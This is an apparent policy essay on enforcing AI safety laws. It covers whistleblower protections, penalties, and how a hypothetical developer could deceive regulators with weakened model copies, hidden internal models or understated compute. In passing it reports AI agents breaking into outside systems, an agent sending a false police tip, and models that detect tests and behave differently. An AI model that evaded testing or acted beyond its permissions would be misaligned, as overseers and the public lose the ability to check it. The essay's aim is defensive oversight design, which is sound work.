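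Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who reported a monthly update on any investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The anonymity may not last, since the Act doesn't forbid a company from working out who wrote a report, and only a few people may have known the facts in it. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim if the company identifies her.

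Covered employees can instead call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This shift helps employees because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. A judge can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53.

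### Four people at Larkfield

The safety evaluator who designed Larkfield's biology trial is clearly a covered employee. She could report the false two-week figure as a violation. She could also report that the model was dangerous, even if Larkfield had followed every rule.

An infrastructure engineer who maintains the servers might notice that nobody used the model after the third day. He could report a violation under the older law if he knew that the developer had promised two weeks in its framework. Whether he could safely report a danger that broke no law depends on how a court reads "responsible for." LawAI explains that the whistleblower sections count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover anyone who works on information security, because they help address that risk, while a narrow reading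 would cover only the safety team.

The biologists were probably contractors hired for the trial. Neither SB 53 nor the older law protects contractors, although LawAI thinks one who worked full-time for a single company for a long time might persuade a court that he was really an employee. A biologist hired for two weeks would have little chance. The people who know best how long the trial lasted are therefore the least protected, and Larkfield could punish them by never hiring them again.

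A researcher who has left Larkfield no longer has a job to lose, but the company might cancel her shares or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. If she signed the agreement on her last day, while still an employee, she could argue that SB 53 barred Larkfield from making it. Her position is weaker if Larkfield waits a year and then punishes her for talking to the Attorney General.

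| Person | Protection for reporting a violation of SB 53 | Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on staff | Yes | Yes, if it meets the catastrophic-risk threshold |
| Infrastructure engineer on staff | Yes | Uncertain |
| Contractor | Probably none | Probably none |
| Departed researcher | Uncertain | Uncertain, and only if she had a covered job |

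### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The experts who advised Governor Newsom had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Amendments in early September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

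Several early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope threatened accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version as a balance. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that the sponsors took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. His spokesman attributed them to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the Public Press' *California's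 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

Gandhi's argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected leaks to the press. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and exempts reports to officials from public-records requests. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a shortened trial would be unlikely to reveal any secrets to a competitor.

The Public Press also overstated one of its criticisms when it reported that SB 53 protects no one before harm occurs except someone who predicts a catastrophe. Any employee can report a violation before anyone gets hurt. The Act's list of incidents, most of which require harm, helps define who is a covered employee but doesn't limit what that employee may report. Rosenberg's objection still applies to dangers that don't involve a violation of the law, because in those cases the employee must have reasonable cause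 to believe that the harm could reach the Act's catastrophic threshold.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU accepts reports from a wider group. At the end of November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool for people professionally connected to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Officials can send follow-up questions to a secure inbox, and the whistleblower can answer without giving a name (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Investigators can rarely question the sender of an anonymous letter. The Commission also opened a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, since they may notice when the model doesn't match its documentation.

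Legal protection followed on August 2, 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover the AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to ban retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law. It also covers former staff, contractors, and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. It can protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time.

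The directive probably does much less for an engineer in San Francisco. National courts in Europe apply it, and they would struggle to reinstate someone an American company fired in California. California's older whistleblower law covers violations of state and federal law, but not of the EU's AI Act. An American employee who reported a breach of the Act to the AI Office might therefore have no protection in Europe or the US, unless the same conduct also violated SB 53 and she reported it to an American authority too.

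The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." That law has no threshold of 50 deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. Whistleblowers normally have to try to alert the employer before going to a public body. In Illinois, the AI law's ban on retaliation takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's general whistleblower law already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers.

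### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). All three were still proposals in August 2026.

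Grassley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. It also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, and could get the job back and receive twice the lost wages. Employers could not use contracts or forced arbitration to remove these rights, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

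Like New York's law, the bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents might break out of their test environment. To be protected under the bill, the employee would have to believe that the danger was real and definite. Under SB 53, the employee would also need reasons to expect a catastrophe, or would have to identify a violation.

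The bill would not cover unpaid outside testers. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a developer could cut off such a tester's access after an inconvenient finding, and the tester would have no claim for retaliation.

### The case for relying on tips

Tips could replace inspection if five conditions held for most serious breaches:

1. Someone inside the company knows what happened.
2. That person understands that it was a breach.
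3. The person is willing to report it.
4. The report reaches an authority that can act on it.
5. The person brings evidence that the authority can use.

A successful tip needs all five conditions to hold. Each is plausible on its own, but if each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Large companies have many potential witnesses, which is the best reason to expect that someone will know about a breach and report it. If 20 people know about a breach and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only two know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, 20 colleagues may all be afraid of the same manager, or each may wait for someone else to speak.

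Developers also divide knowledge among their staff, often for good security reasons. At Larkfield, the biologists know when they stopped work but may never see the published report, and the person who writes it may have only a spreadsheet of results. Neither would know the report was false unless they shared what they knew.

AI agents reduce the number of witnesses further. If an agent runs a safety test and writes the summary, the engineer who started the test might be the only human who knows how it went, or no human might know. Anthropic's staff did not know that its models had broken into three organizations' systems until they searched old test logs, so no employee could have reported the break-ins when they happened. An agent could be set up to report misconduct, but the Anthropic model that contacted the Philadelphia police sent a false tip.

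A witness must also recognize a breach. This would be easy if a framework promised a two-week trial and the trial lasted three days. It would be much harder in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics read the same clause of OpenAI's framework in opposite ways. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights every year or post a notice at work, but doesn't require them to explain which safety promises they have made. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests a public advice service to help employees decide whether they have good reason to suspect a violation.

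Employees can lose a lot of money by speaking out. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and staff often depend on sales the company organizes. Sayidali and colleagues say it's unclear whether the federal bills would treat the loss of shares as retaliation, and the Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention it either.

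Confidentiality agreements that no court would enforce can still deter employees from reporting, because employees may not know the agreements are unenforceable. The federal proposals would let a whistleblower defeat such an agreement in court. SB 53 goes further by forbidding developers to enter into one that blocks a covered employee's protected report. But a $10,000 penalty is unlikely to change how a large company drafts its contracts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a similar rule, and one violation led to an $18 million penalty in the 2024 fiscal year.

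An employee willing to accept these consequences still needs to reach an authority that can act. California's Attorney General can act on a violation of SB 53. If the employee reports a danger that breaks no law, however, LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The AI Office is better placed because it can investigate without suspecting a violation. Both authorities need staff to follow up on reports.

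The last obstacle is that a whistleblower may lack evidence for her claim. A biologist's statement that the trial lasted three days is more useful for verification than anything in Larkfield's report because it is independent of the company, but it is still one person's word against Larkfield's. She may have no access to the logs, and copying them could break her contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people, including contractors, who give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it would not stop Larkfield from ending her contract.

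A whistleblower may not need to copy any records. If she can name the log, the dates and the manager who stopped the trial, the Attorney General can subpoena those records.

### What happens in other industries

Fraud investigators have relied on insiders for much longer than AI regulators have. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. The news media and industry-specific regulators each revealed 13 percent.

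These figures support protecting insiders, who found more frauds than either the auditors or the SEC. But more than four-fifths of the frauds were discovered in other ways. The study couldn't include frauds that nobody discovered, so it can't show how often employees knew and kept quiet.

The prospect of a reward appeared to make employees much more likely to reveal fraud. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where they had little prospect of a reward. Much health-care fraud takes money from the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue over such fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70 percent, of the money that the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's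 *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The firm represents whistleblowers, and its figure describes successful cases under a system built around them, not the share of all fraud that whistleblowers uncovered.

Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 90 percent were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to have moral motives, often mixed with others. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and about half had their careers damaged. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half reported inside their organization first, but more than 80 percent eventually reported outside it. Because the sample includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, it probably makes speaking up look more effective than it usually is.

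In the 19 of these cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so a tip that took as long to arrive could concern a model that nobody uses anymore.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker report that its program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Many awards concern tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they show that a reward program has to sort through many tips. The SEC's program has 30 to 50 employees, which critics consider far too few. An AI program would cover fewer companies and receive fewer tips, but California planned only eight enforcement posts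 for all of SB 53.

None of the AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois offers rewards for information, and Grassley's bill would compensate whistleblowers only for retaliation. Adding SEC-style rewards to SB 53 would achieve little at its current penalties. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, so an award of 10 to 30 percent would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the value of the shares that Kokotajlo risked. European fines could support much larger awards. If Larkfield had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $300 million, and a 10 percent award would be $30 million.

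Some employees of AI companies may be able to claim an award through the SEC's existing whistleblower program. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and they must describe their risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). An employee who knew that a company had misled investors about its safety testing could report that to the SEC, and could receive an award if the penalties exceeded $1 million. The SEC would be investigating what the company told investors, but the same test records could show whether the company had also violated SB 53.

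### Public warnings and reports of a breach

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that received more than 115 million views. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. His case shows that equity doesn't stop every employee from speaking out, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

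Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. This warning about what developers may do gives an enforcer no particular test, document or broken promise to investigate.

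Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Many insiders are willing to discuss the dangers of AI in general. Giving officials confidential evidence against one's own employer is much riskier, and the letter is little evidence of how many signatories would do it.

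David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI could be more useful to an investigator. He led the writing of the company's safety reports and had left by early October, calling its culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. No AI law requires a healthy culture, so his criticism doesn't report a breach either. But someone in Robinson's position would probably know which results the people writing a safety report received and which they left out. The Attorney General could ask him about that under oath, even if he never volunteered a tip.

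Public warnings may influence legislators and help officials identify witnesses. Someone reporting a breach should make a more specific claim, such as that a trial reported as lasting two weeks stopped on the third day.

### Using tips to direct inspection

Tips can't replace inspection because an authority learns too little when none arrive. Suppose that one developer in five seriously breaks its framework each year, and that insiders report half of these breaches. There would still be about a one-in-nine chance that a developer nobody had reported had seriously broken its framework. If inspectors instead examined the relevant records and caught nine breaches in ten, the chance for a developer that passed inspection would be about one in 40.

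If regulators relied on tips, they would focus on companies whose employees feel free to speak. Anthropic's staff criticize their industry in public, while frightened or unusually loyal staff at another company might never complain. Regulators should therefore inspect some of the companies with no complaints, chosen at random.

Tips are most valuable for deciding what to examine. An insider can tell the AI Office that a second trial exists, so it knows to request the records. Checking one specific claim takes far less work than evaluating a whole model, so a small authority could follow up several good tips with the effort that one evaluation would take.

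Investigative powers can protect the whistleblower in return. If the Attorney General subpoenaed only the biologist who had called the hotline, Larkfield would quickly guess who had talked. If he questioned everyone who worked on the trial, she could give her evidence along with the others.

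## Whether the law can reach a developer determined to mislead

Larkfield could have published its false two-week figure for several reasons. A manager at a careless developer might have copied the planned dates into the summary without checking them against the log. Such a developer hides nothing, so one request for the log would expose the mistake. An opportunistic developer would notice the error and leave it in because nobody was likely to ask, but would tell the truth if lying became risky enough. A deceitful developer would choose the false figure in advance, write 11 days of fake log entries, and limit the trial to staff it trusted to keep quiet.

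Audits and document requests work well against carelessness. Penalties matter most to opportunistic developers, who weigh the risk of punishment against the benefit of lying. A deceitful developer does the same but also works to lower its chance of being caught, so it may pass a check that would catch an opportunist.

### The skeptical argument

The case for doubting that the law can reach a deceitful developer has three premises:

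1. A penalty deters lying only if the liar faces a real chance of discovery.
2. Discovery needs evidence that the developer doesn't control.
3. Under the present laws, authorities get most of their evidence from the developer.

If all three hold, a developer that plans its deception faces little legal risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation comes close to this conclusion, warning that without outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

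Companies are more tempted to lie when they are less likely to be caught, although some obey laws they could safely break. Regulators may not need outside evidence to catch a lie, because a company keeps many records for its own purposes and a liar has to falsify all of them consistently. Larkfield could rewrite the trial's log but forget the biologists' timesheets, the building's door records or the lunch bill. An investigator with a subpoena might then find the contradiction from Larkfield's own papers alone.

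The claim that authorities depend on developers is largely correct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures even for computing power, which determines whether these laws cover a model at all, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. But some evidence lies outside a developer's control, and the argument holds only to the extent that this evidence is weak.

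### Evidence the developer doesn't control

Victims have strong reason to investigate, and they can expose failures that a developer misses. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But victims can investigate only after something has gone wrong. If a developer lied about a biology test, there would be no victim until someone used the model to make a weapon.

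Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as usable now, since providers already track the chip type, hours used, power drawn and network traffic of the computers they rent to developers. If Larkfield trained a model with 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, with each chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, which no cloud provider would overlook.

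Billing records show how much computing power a customer bought, but not what its model told the biologists. They don't cover a developer that owns its data centers, as Google does. Some cloud providers have also invested heavily in the developers they serve, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. California's Attorney General can subpoena a cloud company, but Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information only from the model's provider.

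Competitors have a motive to publicize any danger they find in a released model, but a company that cuts its own safety tests short may not want regulators to start examining how the whole industry tests. Employees can reveal what outsiders can't see, but regulators can't rely on them to come forward.

US securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements, a right that the victims of a broken safety framework lack. Only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits under the Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law does too. An investor lawsuit could force Larkfield to hand over internal documents. The damages would depend on the investors' losses and could run to billions of dollars. But investors usually sue after bad news has come out, so their lawsuits increase what Larkfield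 would lose if caught more than they increase its chance of being caught. Until the news comes out, investors benefit from a lie that speeds up a release, because it makes their shares more valuable.

### When deceit pays

Whether these channels deter an opportunist depends partly on the size of the penalty. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper, uses a rule from cryptography: the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. For a regulator, it helps to split the chance of detection in two. Deceit does not pay when

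*p* × *d* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that an authority inspects the relevant conduct, *d* is the share of inspections that would expose the lie, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying.

Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion and its new model will bring in an extra $2 million a day. Cutting the trial from 14 days to three lets Larkfield release the model 11 days early and gain $22 million. The figures below are assumptions, apart from the two legal maximums.

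| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of inspection (*p*) | 25% | 25% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum penalty (*F*) | $1 million for one violation | $300 million (3% of turnover) |
| Expected penalty (*p* × *d* × *F*) | $125,000 | $37.5 million |
| Gain from lying (*G*) | $22 million | $22 million |
| Does lying pay? | Yes | No |

Under SB 53, better inspection could not make lying unprofitable for Larkfield. Even if the state were certain to discover the lie, Larkfield would pay a $1 million penalty and come out $21 million ahead. If the penalty were $10 million, the maximum in an earlier draft of the bill, it would still come out $12 million ahead.

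California could argue that Larkfield committed three violations: a false statement, a failure to follow its own framework and a defective transparency report. The maximum penalty would be $3 million. New York and Illinois set maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so each could collect up to $7 million if it charged the same three violations and treated two as repeats. The three states together could collect up to $17 million, which is still less than Larkfield gained.

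Under SB 53, lying can even cost a developer less than confessing. If Larkfield openly reported that it had cut the trial short, it would almost certainly face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework. If it lied, it would commit two violations but have only a 12.5 percent chance of being caught, for an expected penalty of at most $250,000. A court sets the amount according to severity and might be lenient with a company that confessed, but the Act doesn't guarantee that.

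The AI Act's fines are large enough to deter an opportunist. Facing a $300 million fine, Larkfield would expect to profit from lying only if it believed its chance of being caught was below about 7 percent. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 3 percent of turnover, or more than €9 billion. He gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access to a model, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3 percent for those failures.

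Three things could make the European result less reassuring. The Commission must set a proportionate fine, considering the violation's gravity and duration, and may stay well below the maximum. A deceitful developer can also reduce its chance of being caught. If Larkfield's fake log entries cut that chance from 50 percent to 10 percent, the expected fine would fall to $7.5 million and lying would again be profitable. Finally, the gain could be much larger than $22 million if an early release won customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a competitor.

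### Court orders, market bans and reputation

Larkfield would risk more than fines under the AI laws. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the Attorney General is using against OpenAI, a court can order a company to change its practices and impose up to $2,500 for each violation. A court may count every misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. If Larkfield's false claim reached 100,000 Californian customers and a court counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

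The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the developer more than a fine would. If a fifth of Larkfield's turnover came from the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $500 million in sales. But European hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would suffer too, and Larkfield would know that the Commission would hesitate to cut them off. The Commission could more easily carry out a threat to delay the next model, since nobody depends on it yet.

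Damage to a company's reputation is hard to value in money. A developer that sells to banks and governments probably has more to lose than one whose customers mainly want the lowest price. A developer suffers all these losses only if it is caught, so each must be multiplied by the chance of detection, just as the fine is. Adding another punishment would do little to deter a developer that feels sure it won't be caught.

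### Four deceptions

A deceitful developer would also choose the kind of lie that the available checks are least likely to catch. Larkfield could try any of four:

- leave its second, worse biology trial out of its report
- give the AI Office a weakened copy of its model to test
- use a powerful model inside the company without telling any authority that it exists
- train a model abroad and claim that it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations

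The ratings below are judgments about each channel's chance of catching each deception when Larkfield has planned it carefully.

| Channel | Omitted trial | Weakened copy | Secret internal model | Understated training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's own filings | None | None | None | None |
| Records demanded by an authority | Fair, if it knows what to request | Fair | Low | Fair |
| AI Office's tests of the model | Low | Fair | None | Low |
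| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Victims and incident reports | None before harm occurs | None before harm occurs | Good, but only if the model escapes | None before harm occurs |
| Staff | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Cloud and chip-purchase records | None | None | Fair | Good, if an authority can get them |
| Rivals and outside users | Low | Fair | None | Low |
| Investors | Low | Low | Low | Low |

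**The omitted trial.** New tests could show that the model is dangerous, but not that Larkfield already knew. The Illinois auditor would have the best chance of finding out whether it did. Larkfield might leave the second trial off its list of tests, but a good auditor would compare the list with the company's payments. Invoices from two groups of biologists would be hard to explain if the report described only one trial. Until 2028, uncovering the second trial would depend mainly on an employee telling the authorities what to request.

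If the weakened copy did worse than the public version on ordinary biology questions, the AI Office's testers would probably notice, so a careful developer would remove only the dangerous knowledge. The public version would refuse to explain how to produce a pathogen and the copy would be unable to, so both would look safe. To find the difference, testers would need the original model without its safeguards, which Larkfield had avoided giving them. They would probably discover the switch only through Larkfield's engineers or its records of past versions. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to give the Commission access to a model, and supplying a different model should count as such a failure.

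A quarterly summary for Cal OES that left out Larkfield's secret internal model, its most powerful, would almost certainly be misleading. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, though Larkfield might invoke the Act's exclusion for research.

The AI Office can't test a model it has never heard of, and rivals can't buy access to it. Larkfield's own staff are the most likely to reveal it, because a model is worth little to a company unless many people use it. People could also discover the model if it escaped, which is how the public learned about some of OpenAI's experimental work. Otherwise, the main evidence would be a large amount of computing power that Larkfield couldn't account for.

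Training its models abroad would not in itself remove Larkfield's duties. Stan reports that the EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and doesn't mention where. The RAISE Act is narrower, but it covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

If a developer moved its training abroad, the evidence would be harder to obtain. A foreign cloud company might ignore a Californian subpoena, or its government might forbid it to comply. Outsiders could use the model's abilities to estimate how much computing power its training took, but if the developer claimed that better methods had reduced the amount needed, that would be difficult to disprove.

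*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 of these chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and the American threshold in about 290 days. A patient developer could therefore train a covered model at a site that satellites might miss.

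Public tracking of AI chips also leaves wide gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, so a regulator would often know which company to ask.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

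Volkswagen deceived regulators about its diesel cars for years, until independent testers measured the cars' emissions outside the laboratory. The company's software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls. It reduced them on the road, so regulators were in effect testing a cleaner car than the one Volkswagen sold.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in ordinary driving. It had expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. The researchers measured emissions with portable equipment in the cars, and in May 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

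The road tests did not prove deceit, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that it said would fix them. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the cars' original software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and US courts sent two of its employees to prison.

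The closest equivalent for AI would be outsiders testing the public version of a model and comparing the results with its developer's report. They can do this more quickly and cheaply than the university could test cars. But the West Virginia researchers had a legal limit to compare their measurements with, and Volkswagen couldn't replace the cars it had already sold. An AI developer runs its model on its own servers, where it may be able to identify a tester's account and can change the model overnight. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently without anyone at the company planning it.

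American regulators could also withhold approval of Volkswagen's cars for the following year, and this leverage got an answer that a year of questions had not. A frontier developer doesn't need approval from the AI Office or any of the three states before it releases a model.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear program

Inspectors can check everything a country declares and still miss the most important facts, as they did in Iraq. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. Throughout the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha, the same complex that the inspectors visited.

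The discovery followed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to let inspectors into places it had not declared. Intelligence, including a defector's account, helped the inspectors decide where to look. In June, they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program the next month.

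In May 1997, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol. In countries that accept it, inspectors can ask about more activities, visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples that might reveal traces of nuclear material. The change took six years despite the alarming discovery.

AI regulators mostly examine what developers declare, much as nuclear inspectors before 1991 mostly examined what states declared. They also lack some of the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors later used. Uranium leaves particles on walls and clothing, but someone can delete a model or copy it to another country without leaving a physical trace in the building. But a company is much weaker than a state. It can't fire warning shots at officials, and a court can freeze its bank accounts.

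The United States and its allies made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq partly because they were convinced that it had again been building weapons of mass destruction. They found no active program. Cankaya uses that failure to warn against treating an ambiguous technical signal as proof of cheating. A missing log at Larkfield, for example, might result from deceit or a broken server. He recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly until they can tell what caused it.

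### Surprise tests and preserved logs

Unannounced access would help most if Larkfield had given officials a weakened copy of its model. Officials could buy ordinary accounts under names that Larkfield wouldn't recognize and compare the public model with the copy they had received. To test versions without safeguards, they would need a right to arrive at short notice and test whatever was on the company's servers. The AI Office has no such right to enter, and a few hours' warning might be enough for the company to switch models.

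A simpler safeguard would be a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Larkfield could send the AI Office a hash of each model version when training ended. Testers could later check that the copy they received matched one of those versions. They would still have to confirm that Larkfield had registered every version and that its servers were running the one it named.

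Hashes could protect test logs as well. In Cankaya's design, the company keeps its confidential records and the inspector receives only their signed hashes. The inspector can later choose records at random and have them checked in a secure environment. If Larkfield had to send a hash of its log every evening, it couldn't invent 11 days of entries after the trial. An official who checked two of the 14 days at random would have about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one when the biologists weren't there.

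Larkfield could still write fake entries each evening, but it would have to plan the lie from the start and keep the timesheets and door records consistent with it. Preserved logs would also not reveal a second trial that Larkfield never registered. Unfavorable drug trials have gone unreported in the same way, and since 2007 US law has required sponsors to register many clinical trials publicly soon after they begin. A similar rule for safety tests would let regulators see when a registered test had no reported result. Registering tests and preserving logs would probably be the cheapest of these remedies to introduce, because they need new rules but hardly any new technology.

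### Personal liability

SB 53 and the AI Act penalize the company, so the people who decide to lie may lose nothing themselves. A manager who expects a bonus for an early release might accept a 12.5 percent chance that Larkfield will pay a fine, but probably not the same chance of going to prison. Personal liability would therefore help most with deceptions that a few senior people must approve, such as leaving out a bad result or hiding a model.

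Legislators who want to make executives personally liable for what their companies tell regulators can copy existing laws. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and any who willfully certify a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes some senior managers criminally liable if they fail to take reasonable steps to ensure that their company answers the regulator's information requests. In California, anyone who knowingly lies under oath in response to a subpoena from the Attorney General already risks prosecution for perjury.

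An executive who had to certify that the trial lasted two weeks would want written confirmation from the person who ran it. If the trial had been shorter, that person would have to lie in writing or refuse. But the threat of liability could make engineers less willing to record doubts or work on safety reports, and a company might choose a junior signatory to take the blame. Liability should cover knowing or reckless falsehoods by people with real authority and exclude honest mistakes about a model's abilities.

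### Accounting for computing power

Independent accounting for computing power would compare the amount available to a developer with the amount it reports using. This would address secret internal models and understated training runs, which the other remedies do little about. It would not reveal an omitted biology test result, because testing uses very little computing power compared with training.

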